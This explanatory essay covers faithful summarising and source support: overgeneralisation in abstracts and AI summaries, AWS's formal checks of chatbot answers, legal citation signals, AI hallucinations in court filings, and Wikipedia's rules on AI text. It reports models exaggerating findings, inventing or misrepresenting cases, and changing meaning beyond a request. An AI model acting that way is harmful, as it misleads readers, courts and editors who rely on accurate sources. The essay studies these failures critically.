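Authors often generalise in their own abstracts, and did so in 88 of the 100 from the general science journals. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman, 2020) reports that generics are common in psychology articles and that readers consider findings more important when authors state them as generics. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts go from a result about particular models to a claim about AI in general.

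If the drug trial's abstract had included the sentence "The drug helps older people", a summary that repeated it would be a faithful paraphrase, and any overreach would come from the abstract. A reader who compared the two would find nothing wrong, and would have to read the methods to discover that nobody in the trial was over 75.

If the authors wrote only that more patients improved, the model added the generalisation. Even if the generalisation is reasonable, the summary credits the authors with a conclusion they didn't draw. Putting "According to the authors" in front of the sentence, as in the test by Rashkin and colleagues, makes the misattribution clear. The error comes from both the authors and the model when the abstract generalises, the full article states the limits, and a model that had the full article leaves them out.

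Chin-Yee suggests in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models may pick up the habit of making broad claims from the texts used to train them. The people who rate answers during training may also prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Under either explanation, it is still an error for a model to widen a carefully limited claim in the text it is summarising.

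Grawitch argues that a useful summary has to generalise somewhat. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious parts of the scientific literature, and authors routinely go further in their discussion sections. People read summaries to learn what a result means, so some of the "overgeneralisations" may be inferences that any sensible reader would make. Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. They write that science needs to generalise when the evidence warrants it, and they didn't judge whether any particular generalisation was warranted. Their rates therefore measure how often models went beyond the source, and the share of false claims could be much lower.

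The objection works well for the coffee summary, where little changed except the tense, but it doesn't justify calling dulaglutide "safe" based on a conclusion about blood sugar. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also summarised whole articles, including the discussion sections, without generalising significantly more than the authors had. They were writing for doctors, who can draw the wider conclusion themselves. Patients may need someone to draw it for them, and then need to see which part the study found and which part was inferred.

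### Wording that shows the step

If the headline experiment is right, the past tense alone isn't enough for a general audience. Clelland and Haigh found that adding "some", as in "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking", made a headline seem slightly less general, and they advise writers to state explicitly that a finding isn't universal. But "The drug helps some older people" could suggest that the drug works for certain patients and not others, which a difference between two group totals doesn't show.

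Peters and colleagues asked people how best to report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who chose, 64% preferred "This study suggests that" the treatment is effective, and only 6% preferred the unqualified generic claim that it is effective. Many disliked "might", and one pointed out that nobody needs a study to say that a treatment might be effective. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was easiest for non-experts "to interpret and use".

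The phrase "this study suggests" signals an inference but doesn't tell readers whom the study included. Naming the group gives readers that information and needn't make the claim sound weak. The rules for grading research takeaways in *CalBrief* (2026) don't penalise a narrow conclusion, as long as its wording stays within what the researchers measured and the evidence supports it directly.

A summary of the drug trial could read: "In a trial of 240 people aged 60 to 75, twice as many improved on the drug as on placebo, which suggests that it may help others of that age." A reader can check everything before "which suggests" against the source passage, and an 80-year-old can see that the trial included no one their age. If there is only room for a headline, "Drug helped people aged 60 to 75 in trial" still includes the age range.

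## Checking deductions with formal logic in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A computer can check whether a deduction follows from its source if someone first translates the source and the claim into formal logic. Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that does both the translation and the checking. Its customers run chatbots that answer questions about written rules, such as refund terms, mortgage conditions or staff leave. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the method and reports tests of it. Nearly all of these researchers work at AWS.

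### From a leave policy to a verdict

The customer starts by uploading the policy document. Software cuts it into passages, and a language model picks out the statements that express rules and rewrites them in formal logic. This produces a list of variables, each with a description in plain English, and a list of rules that connect them. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* has a small example about parental leave with three variables: whether the employee works full-time, how many months they have worked there, and whether they are eligible. One rule connects them:

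`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow means "if ... then", and each symbol comes before the things it applies to. The whole formula means that an employee who works full-time and has more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave.

When an employee asks the chatbot a question, three language models separately translate the question and the answer into the same variables. The facts about the employee become premises, and the chatbot's conclusion becomes the claim. By default, the check continues only if all three translations mean the same thing.

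The rest of the check doesn't use a language model. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that fit a set of formulas, takes the rules and the premises and looks for a case in which the claim is true. It also looks for a case in which the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim must be true. These are the results for the leave rule:

| Premises | Chatbot's claim | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Verdict |
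|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Yes | No | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 18 months | Eligible | Yes | Yes, if the employee is part-time | Satisfiable |
| Full-time, 3 months | Eligible | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

"Valid" means the rules and premises entail the claim, and "invalid" means they contradict it. "Satisfiable" means they do neither, so the claim follows only with a further assumption.

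The verdict on the employee with three months of service follows from the formula above, which covers people who meet the conditions and leaves everyone else's eligibility open. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives nearly the same case as an example of an *invalid* answer, under a policy that "Employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave". Most people would take that sentence to mean that *only* those employees get it. To get "invalid", the policy needs a second rule that anyone who fails the conditions is not eligible. Whether to add that rule depends on the rest of the policy, since another clause might give newer staff leave.

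For a satisfiable claim, the tool returns both cases the solver found. If an employee has 18 months of service and their working hours aren't mentioned, they are full-time in one case and part-time in the other, which shows that the missing premise is whether they work full-time. The chatbot can then ask about this or give the valid answer "If you work full-time, you are eligible." In An and colleagues' tests, a language model that got this feedback turned 69% of satisfiable answers into valid ones within five attempts.

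The tool can return seven verdicts. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The claim must be true |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The claim must be false |
| Satisfiable | Neither of these | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises conflict with the rules or with each other, or the rules conflict among themselves |
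| Translation ambiguous | Too few models agree | The text has more than one plausible translation |
| No translations | No suitable variables | Some or all of the text is about something the rules don't cover |
| Too complex | Over the size limits | The tool can't process the text in the time allowed |

The tool has to rule out "impossible" before it tests for "valid", because contradictory premises entail everything. Without that check, if an employee claimed to be both full-time and part-time, the tool could prove any answer.

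### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026). In An and colleagues' main test, the tool recognised 15 of every 100 correct answers, though a buyer could easily take AWS's figure to mean that it recognises 99.

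That test used questions about 59 documents, with human-written answers. The researchers made wrong answers from correct ones by removing a condition, attaching the wrong one or merging contradictory ones. They checked each of 563 answers three times, giving 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the translated rules beforehand. The table compares the tool with a version that uses a single translation, and with a language model that read the document and judged the answer.

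| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 7.3% |

The paper's closest match to the advertised figure is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness, which is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. Accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

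An and colleagues defend the measure by citing the needs of the tool's customers. A company whose chatbot has thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often a wrong answer will slip through, and it can send answers the tool doesn't approve to a human. That is reasonable for the company, but a reader who sees the word "valid" needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which here was about one in 18. Sonnet's approvals were wrong about one time in 14, a difference that could be due to chance, and Sonnet approved more than three times as many correct answers. A third of the answers in this test were wrong by design, so both rates would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes. On these numbers, a formal proof from uncorrected rules isn't much more trustworthy than a good model's opinion. Its advantage is that a person can inspect the rules and see what went wrong.

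Some rejected answers can pass after revision. With policies from six businesses, which people had corrected, only 9% of a chatbot's answers were valid at first, and 46% were valid after three rounds of feedback and rewriting. The same tool decided which answers were valid, so the increase shows that more answers passed its check, not that all of them were correct.

All these figures come from AWS and its co-authors. The altered test set isn't public either, so outsiders can't repeat the main test exactly.

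### Where the translation goes wrong

The solver's reasoning is exact, so its verdict is right if the formulas mean what the original text means. But language models write the formulas, and AWS warns customers that this step can introduce errors. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives the example of an employee who mentions two years of service. If the description of the length-of-service variable doesn't specify months, the translation may record 2 instead of 24, and the solver would then use two months of service in its reasoning.

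The same guide seems to contain an error. A comment above one formula says it gives leave to full-time employees "with 12+ months", which normally includes someone with exactly 12, but the formula requires *more* than 12. Because AWS recommends counting only complete months, an employee with twelve and a half months counts as having 12 and is also excluded. These employees would get "satisfiable" where the policy as described would give "valid". The solver's output would not reveal the error, so a person would notice it only by comparing the formula with the comment.

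Using three models catches errors that only one of them makes, but it can't catch a misreading that all three share. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that a model translating an ambiguous requirement "may silently commit to one reading among several". If all three models produce the same reading, the tool will report full confidence. An and colleagues found an ambiguous sentence in Ryanair's refund policy, which says passengers may get a refund if their departure is at least five hours late. It is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight.

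Other rules are clear to people but hard to put into logic. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) gives the example of a website that removes posts if they are both "hateful" and an immediate threat. The "and" is easy to formalise, but "hateful" isn't.

A valid verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student wants to use a fake doctor's note to hand in homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it's genuine, the tool may mark the answer valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it couldn't translate, so anyone relying on the verdict should check that list.

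### Checking the rules before relying on them

Someone who knows the policy therefore has to check the rules. The tool can display them in English as "if ... then" sentences, which it builds from fixed templates, so no language model can introduce a new error at that step. It also produces a fidelity report, which breaks the document into numbered statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, a statement with no rules or variables attached may be a part of the document that the translation missed, and a rule with no supporting statement may be one that the software inferred.

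An and colleagues tried this with the Ryanair policy, which begins with a broad rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel on it. The exceptions come much later. The tool had translated the broad rule and the exceptions into logic without connecting them. When the researchers tested the correct answer that a passenger denied boarding can get a refund, the tool returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules, which made the fault easy to find.

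After several hours of corrections to the rules, the tool approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. This is encouraging, but with only 18 wrong answers tested, the true rate at which the tool approves wrong answers could still be as high as about 15%. The team had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the questions were new.

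Longer documents produce more rules to review. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, which would take more than 24 hours to read once at a minute each. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature to reduce this work by changing the rules automatically until they pass the customer's tests, though the tests then have to be correct.

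This arrangement spares the reader most of the work of checking. An expert checks the translation once, and thousands of employees can then rely on it. Each employee still has to confirm that the premises match their own situation, but that takes only a few seconds if the chatbot displays the premises.

### The unstated premises in an answer about two films

Most cited answers don't come from a rulebook that somebody has already translated into formal logic, so the reader has to find the premises. In their study of rewording, Worledge and colleagues asked a model whether the directors of *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and the 2006 film *Joy Division* come from the same country. The model had four quotes to work with, and its shortened answer was "No". It explained that the first film's director, Enrique Dawi, was Argentine and the second's, Reg Traviss, was British.

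The answer looks like a simple deduction, but it needs more than the four quotes:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| Dawi directed *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* | Quote 1 |
| Dawi was an Argentine film director | Quote 2 |
| Traviss directed *Joy Division* | Quote 3 |
| Traviss is a British film director | Quote 4 |
| An "Argentine film director" comes from Argentina and a "British film director" comes from Britain | Unstated |
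| Neither man also comes from the other's country | Unstated |
| Each name refers to the same man in both quotes | Unstated |
| Neither film had a second director | Unstated |

A "British film director" is usually from Britain, but the phrase could also describe someone who was born in Buenos Aires and built a career in London. Whether that person "comes from" Britain depends on if the question is about birth, citizenship or home. People can also have two nationalities, so if Traviss were both British and Argentine, all four quotes could be true and the answer would be wrong.

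Translating the question into logic can hide this premise. If someone gives each director a single "country" variable, the solver will prove that the two men come from different countries, because the variable can't hold two nationalities. With a separate yes-or-no variable for each country, the solver would return "satisfiable" until someone added the missing premise. AWS warns about the same mistake, using the example of a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher.

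The answer also cites only quotes 1, 3 and 4, although quote 2 is the only one that describes Dawi as Argentine. Quote 1 describes the *film* as Argentine, so a reader who opens only the cited sources would have to assume that Argentine films have Argentine directors. That assumption is weak, since the other film, *Joy Division*, is British, German and Hungarian and has a British director. The answer's sentence is therefore close to a deduction from all four quotes, but not from the three it cites.

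### Which premises a reader needs to see

Few readers would want an answer about two films to list all eight premises, and the list could easily be longer because, as Sarkar and colleagues admit, almost any inference can seem to need an unstated premise. They suggest starting from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a "warrant" links the evidence to the claim. But a sceptic can always ask for another warrant to justify using the first, so an answer that had to show every warrant would never end.

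This account began by suggesting that only premises a reasonable person might reject should count, but someone still has to decide which those are. They can use the solver's method, which is to assume the stated premises are true and look for a case in which the conclusion is false. In the cat on the mat example, that case would need a cat that isn't an animal, so the premise that cats are animals can go unstated. In the leave policy example, the case is a part-time employee. The person asking could well be one, so the answer has to state the premise that rules this case out.

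The film directors example falls between these two. Dual nationality is common enough to be possible here, but the premise isn't worth stating in a quiz. It would be worth stating if a film fund were deciding whether two directors counted as coming from different countries, because money would depend on the answer. So whether to state the premise depends on what the reader will do with the answer as well as on how likely the premise is to be false.

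*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates each step of a model's written reasoning into logic and tests whether it follows from what came before. When a step doesn't follow, the system looks for a premise that would make it follow, and labels the premise's source as the question, the document or common sense. In the paper's example, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and the model reasons that he is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth.

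Feng and colleagues had another language model rate the premises on three sets of questions. It rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable but only 77% to 81% necessary, so an interface that displayed all of them would be cluttered. Readers most need to see the 7% to 16% rated unacceptable, because the argument is most likely to fail there.

### What displayed steps add, and why they aren't proof

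Showing the steps lets a reader check a conclusion one piece at a time. Someone who doubts the answer about the two films can see that it depends on Dawi's nationality and look up only quote 2. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that the reader still has to judge the premises but no longer has to find them.

A model can write steps that look orderly but lead to a wrong conclusion. An and colleagues give an example about an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission in credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says it isn't enough.

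Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer valid. They worked out that the visit would cost $35.75, and every line of their arithmetic is right. Both then dismissed the credits in a sentence or two, without a calculation, because using them would reduce the discount. In fact the credits make the visit cheaper:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
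|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.13 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The senior can get in with six cents to spare. Automated Reasoning checks returned "satisfiable" for the chatbot's answer, along with a case in which the visitor buys 15 credits. Most people would call the answer wrong, because a visitor who asks "Can I visit?" wants to know whether *any* way of paying would work. Newer models might well notice the credits. Still, steps that a model asserts without working out deserve the closest look. The error here was in the one step that had no sum, so a reader who checked the models' sums would have found no mistake.

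Sarkar and colleagues add another reason for caution: a model's explanation of its reasoning doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. Like the origin of a claim, this doesn't determine whether the conclusion follows. A model could guess an answer and then write a sound argument for it, or accurately describe a process that contained a mistake.

An argument can pass a formal test and still have a false conclusion. Feng and colleagues ran their system on the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On puzzles made of short artificial facts and rules, 94% of the answers whose reasoning passed were correct, compared with 76% of all answers. On biomedical questions based on research abstracts, the figures differed only slightly, at 84% and 81%, and only a quarter of the arguments passed. For each argument that passed, the solver had proved that the conclusion followed from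 the translated premises, but a language model had supplied both the premises and the translation.

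## Legal citation signals and Wikipedia's rule against combining sources

Citations in American legal writing show how much a reader must infer to get from a court decision to a lawyer's claim. In a brief, which sets out one side's arguments for a judge, a citation follows most statements about the law. A signal, which is a word or two before the citation, shows how the cited decision relates to the statement. The standard definitions of signals come from *The Bluebook*, a citation manual that four university law journals compile.

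### What the signals mean

A citation with no signal indicates the most direct support. According to the State Bar of Arizona, lawyers mostly use one when the source explicitly states the rule. They also use one after a quotation, or when the sentence has already named the source. *See* means that the claim "obviously follows from" the source but isn't stated there, so connecting the two takes an "inferential step."

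*See also* introduces further support. Georgetown Law's *BLUEBOOK SIGNALS EXPLAINED* (2022) calls it a "step down" from *see*, and NLU Delhi's *RESEARCH HANDBOOK FOR LL.M. AND PHD* says writers commonly use it after citing a more direct source. *Cf.*, from the Latin for "compare", introduces a source that supports the claim only by analogy, and *but see* introduces one that supports the opposite claim.

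A lawyer could cite the invented drug trial like this (the other trials in the table are invented too):

| Claim | Citation | What the reader should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved. | Trial report | The report states this |
| Twice as many patients improved on the drug as on placebo. | *See* trial report | The report has the numbers, but the reader has to do the division |
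| The drug helps people aged 60 to 75. | *See also* second trial | Another trial adds some support |
| The same | *Cf.* trial of a similar drug | The support depends on how alike the two drugs are |
| The same | *But see* larger trial | This trial points the other way |

The writer can also add an explanatory parenthetical, a short note in brackets after the citation. LawProse's *Sweat the Signals* recommends these notes for explaining how the source relates to the claim, and the Oregon State Bar recommends them for *cf.* in particular, since an analogy doesn't help readers who don't know what the two cases have in common. In "*Cf.* trial of a similar drug (same dose, patients aged 30 to 50)", the matching dose supports the analogy, while the age range is a reason to doubt it. After *see*, a parenthetical can give the figures the reader needs to repeat the step, as in "*See* trial report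 (40 of 120 improved on the drug, 20 of 120 on placebo)". The reader can then check the division without opening the report, but still needs the report to check that the writer copied the figures correctly.

Georgetown Law gives a real example. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that a dental cavity may qualify as a "serious medical need". A writer who states this can cite the decision with no signal. If the writer claimed instead that a cracked tooth may qualify, the same decision would support the claim only by analogy, and the honest signal would be *cf.*

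### Where the labels are vague

The signals divide claims differently from the support relations used so far. A citation with no signal can follow a quotation, a paraphrase or a simple compression, and only the quotation marks distinguish the first from the other two. *See* covers deductions, but lawyers also need a signal for rules they infer from a series of decisions. *I Can See Clearly Now* (Smith, 2015) discusses *see* in connection with such "induced rules". Suppose courts ordered landlords to return a deposit in five cases where the landlord kept no list of damage. A lawyer might conclude that landlords must keep a list, though none of the five decisions states that rule. A sixth decision could prove the lawyer wrong, but no new trial could change the division behind "twice as many". If *see* precedes both claims, the reader knows that each involves an inference but not which kind.

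Smith writes that many lawyers misuse *see*, and the Tarlton Law Library calls it probably the most used "(and abused)" signal. Guides also disagree about what it means. Budget Counsel's *Budget Process Law Annotated* says its citations follow *The Bluebook* but defines *see* to mean that the source "directly supports" the claim, so a reader who had learned that definition wouldn't look for an inferential step. The Oregon State Bar recounts that a rival citation manual left *see also* out of its first edition, apparently because it was so close to other signals, and then put it back.

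The Alabama Lawyer's *Mixed Signals* warns that signals and their parentheticals can make a brief long and its paragraphs unwieldy. It adds that a brief full of *cf.* and *but see* probably has too many citations.

The more basic limit is that the writer chooses the signal. The signal is itself a claim about how the source relates to the writer's statement, and it can be just as wrong as the statement. Crossref's *Introductory Signals* describes the system as a form of "citation typing", and researchers have since tried to have software add similar labels to AI-generated sentences.

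### AI errors in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI errors in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. It sorts the errors mainly into three categories: invented cases or other material, false quotations, and real sources that the filing misrepresented. One decision can involve all three.

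| Decision | Invented | False quotes | Misrepresented | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 | $5,000 fine |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* (July 2025) | 4 | 2 | 5 | $6,000 in sanctions |
| *Matter of Matos* (November 2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 | Public censure of the lawyer |

*Mata v. Avianca* is famous for the court cases that ChatGPT made up, but the entry also lists seven misrepresentations.

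Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Most of the people involved aren't lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill AI counted in October, 885 came from people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

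Breakdowns by category are older. Burton examined 342 American cases up to October 2025 in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. An analysis on Social Science Space, which runs to mid-December 2025, also found that invented citations were the most common type. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were frequent too.

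Those rankings cover only the errors courts noticed, so they probably understate misrepresentation. Anyone who looks up an invented case can discover that it doesn't exist, but a misrepresented case is real, so the error enters the database only if an opponent or a judge reads the case. The recent decline may also be partly an illusion, because if better tools remove the invented cases, the remaining errors are the ones courts are most likely to miss. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had noticed a change by February 2026, when it wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law.

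### A real case cited for the wrong point

In April 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found both kinds of error in one motion in *An v. Archblock*. The man who filed it was representing himself and had asked the court to make the other side hand over evidence, a process called discovery. He cited a real decision, *Terramar*, for a point about discovery, but that decision was about whether to dismiss a lawsuit because the court had no power over the defendant, and it didn't involve discovery.

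His motion also quoted another real decision, *Deutsch*, as stating that "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery". *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant and does not contain that sentence. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, could not find the quotation in any federal or state case on Westlaw, a large legal database. According to Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), the man admitted using AI but insisted he had confirmed all the citations. The Delaware Court of Chancery let him off with a warning and ordered him to include a statement about AI use in every future filing.

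Each kind of error needs a different check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that looks up a citation among more than 18 million and takes the reader to the case, if there is one. This exposes an invented case in seconds, and a text search of the decision exposes a false quotation almost as fast. For checking whether a real case supports the point, Hicks offers only "a careful read of the cited case".

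Reading takes longest because showing that a decision doesn't support a claim means ruling out every passage that might, while a single passage can show that it does. Keyword searches help only a little, since the court may have made the point in other words, and they can also mislead. A decision might contain the sentence "The plaintiff argues that no party can stay discovery on its own" and then reject the argument two pages later. *Terramar* was an easy case because a lawyer can see from the first page or so what kind of motion it dealt with. A decision about discovery that came out the other way or on narrower grounds would take much longer.

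Another Delaware case shows how a false quotation can become harder to find. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations. The lawyer responsible, Richard Rollo, chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), Rollo filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A text search would have caught the false quotations in the first version, but anyone checking the second had to read the decisions. Will, who also handled this case, fined Rollo $2,500 and didn't penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

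Some lawyers have instead removed the source and kept the claim. According to Vaquill AI, a federal court in Oregon found in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that it was a coverup to delete the fake cases from a filing but leave in the statements of law they had supposedly supported.

Hicks also lists an error that even a careful reading of the cited case won't reveal. The case may fully support the claim, but a later court may have overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated each case. The established citators require paid subscriptions, but Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks's article appeared, is building a free one.

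### What Wikipedia editors may do with a source

Wikipedia doesn't use citation signals. Its editors put a numbered footnote after a statement, and its policies limit how far the statement can depart from the source. The main limit is the no original research policy, which bars any conclusion not stated in the sources.

| What the editor does | Allowed? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a source | Yes, if the meaning stays the same | "40 of the 120 patients given the drug got better" |
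| Summarises a long discussion | Yes, if the summary reflects the source's conclusions | "The report found that more patients improved on the drug" |
| Does a routine calculation | Yes, if editors agree that it is correct and reflects the source fairly | George Harrison's age when an album came out |
| Compares statistics from studies with different methods | No | Improvement rates from two trials that define "improved" differently |
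| Interprets a primary source, such as a report of a new experiment | Only if a reliable secondary source has published the interpretation | "The drug is worth prescribing" |
| Joins A and B to reach a new conclusion C | Only if a reliable source has made the same argument about the same topic | See below |

Editors call the last move synthesis. Wiki Education's *No original research*, a lesson for new editors, gives an invented example. In it, a government report from 2003 records a fine for a factory that dumped hazardous waste in a river, and an ecology journal records that a frog species in the river went extinct in 2003. An editor can report both facts but can't write that the pollution contributed to the extinction, because that claim appears in neither source.

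The conclusion in the frog claim is at least explicit, so a reader can see what to doubt. The policy's own example is a more subtle sentence, which begins with the United Nations' official aim of keeping the peace and continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars".

Both halves may have a good source, yet the "but" implies that the UN has failed. Changing "but" to "and", and "160 wars" to "only 160 wars", implies the opposite from the same two facts. A checker that split either version into claims and looked each one up would pass it, since the sources give the objective and the number of wars. It would miss the unsupported implication, which comes from "but" in the first version and from "and" and "only" in the second.

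In a longer example, an editor defends an author against a charge of plagiarism by arguing that the author's conduct doesn't meet the definition in a Harvard writing manual. The argument may well be sound, but it breaks the rule because it relies on an unstated premise, that the manual's definition should settle the dispute. The manual has nothing to do with the dispute, no source has argued for the premise, and a reasonable person could reject it.

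Wikipedia has these restrictions because nobody knows who wrote a given sentence or what that person knows about the subject. For primary sources, the policy limits editors to facts that "any educated person with access to the primary source" could verify without specialist knowledge. An editor could therefore write "Twice as many improved" but not "The drug helps older people", because judging the second claim takes knowledge of medicine and of other trials.

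### What the rule excludes

Taken literally, the ban also covers conclusions that follow almost certainly from the sources. Under the policy, an editor could write that Enrique Dawi was Argentine and Reg Traviss is British, citing a source for each. Wikipedia's page on combining sources confirms that one sentence can rest on several sources even when none of them contains all of it. But neither source states that the two directors come from different countries. Most editors would probably let that conclusion stand, though a strict one might object that either man could have dual nationality.

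Even the exception for arithmetic causes disputes. An archive of Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard includes a discussion of the Shepherds Flat Wind Farm in Oregon, whose article gave a calculated average output of 228 megawatts, and later 230. An editor can calculate such an average simply by dividing a year's energy by the hours in a year. It is harder to settle whether the result is "a meaningful reflection of the sources", because that depends on where the yearly figure came from and whether it was a forecast or a measurement.

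On another page of the noticeboard, an editor complained that if such simple truths counted as research, Wikipedia could be nothing but "a collection of quotes". The editor wanted to state that only five "Latin Europeans" had made significant contributions to science and engineering in a certain period, and compared this to counting five red apples among other fruit. The complaint has some force, but the example is poor because deciding which contributions are "significant" takes more judgment than seeing which apples are red, and the policy leaves that judgment to published experts.

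A bigger problem is that useful conclusions may never appear in Wikipedia. If two small trials have similar results, an editor can describe each one but must wait for a review article before saying what they show together. The wait is sensible in medicine, and somebody will probably write the review. But perhaps nobody will ever publish a connection between two sources on a village's history or an obscure film, even if it is obvious to anyone who has read both.

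### AI-written articles with real sources

Wiki Education, a non-profit that runs programmes for new editors, mostly university students, tested how often AI-written articles meet these rules. Its January 2026 report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, describes how it ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

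Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, though the staff had expected many. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that a statement cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Checking only that the sources existed would therefore have caught about 12 articles, while roughly 120 or more had claims that their sources didn't support.

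The two-thirds figure counts articles, not claims, and Wiki Education doesn't explain how many bad sentences it took for an article to fail. It also didn't report a similar check of articles that Pangram hadn't flagged. Some of those would surely have failed too, because people also cite sources carelessly. The reviewers knew which articles they were checking, which may have made them stricter. These limitations wouldn't explain articles in which almost every citation failed, but they mean the study can't show how much worse AI made things. The study also covers only text from mid-2025 and earlier, and newer chatbots may do better.

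A claim that fails verification may still be true, but a reader can't tell that from the article, and it counts as unsupported under Wikipedia's rules either way.

Wiki Education also concluded that verifying an AI-written article takes its staff much longer than researching and writing one themselves. It has since moved part of that work to the people who add the text. According to its July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), when Pangram flags text, the staff remove it from any live article and ask the contributor to confirm each claim and quote the paragraph that supports it. If the contributor can do this, the text can go back, and the staff can compare each claim with a short passage instead of searching a whole article or book. The share of student articles that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10% since the organisation began intervening in mid-2025, although some students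 may have become better at disguising AI text.

### The March 2026 restriction

Wikipedia's editors went further and restricted the use of language models. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, they accepted a new rule for the English edition on 20 March 2026 after months of debate, when they were receiving more reports about AI text than they could handle. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content". An earlier version had prohibited only using them to write new articles from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

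One of the two exceptions lets editors ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning "such that it isn't supported by the sources cited". For example, changing "may help" to "helps" would make a claim stronger than a source that only says "may help".

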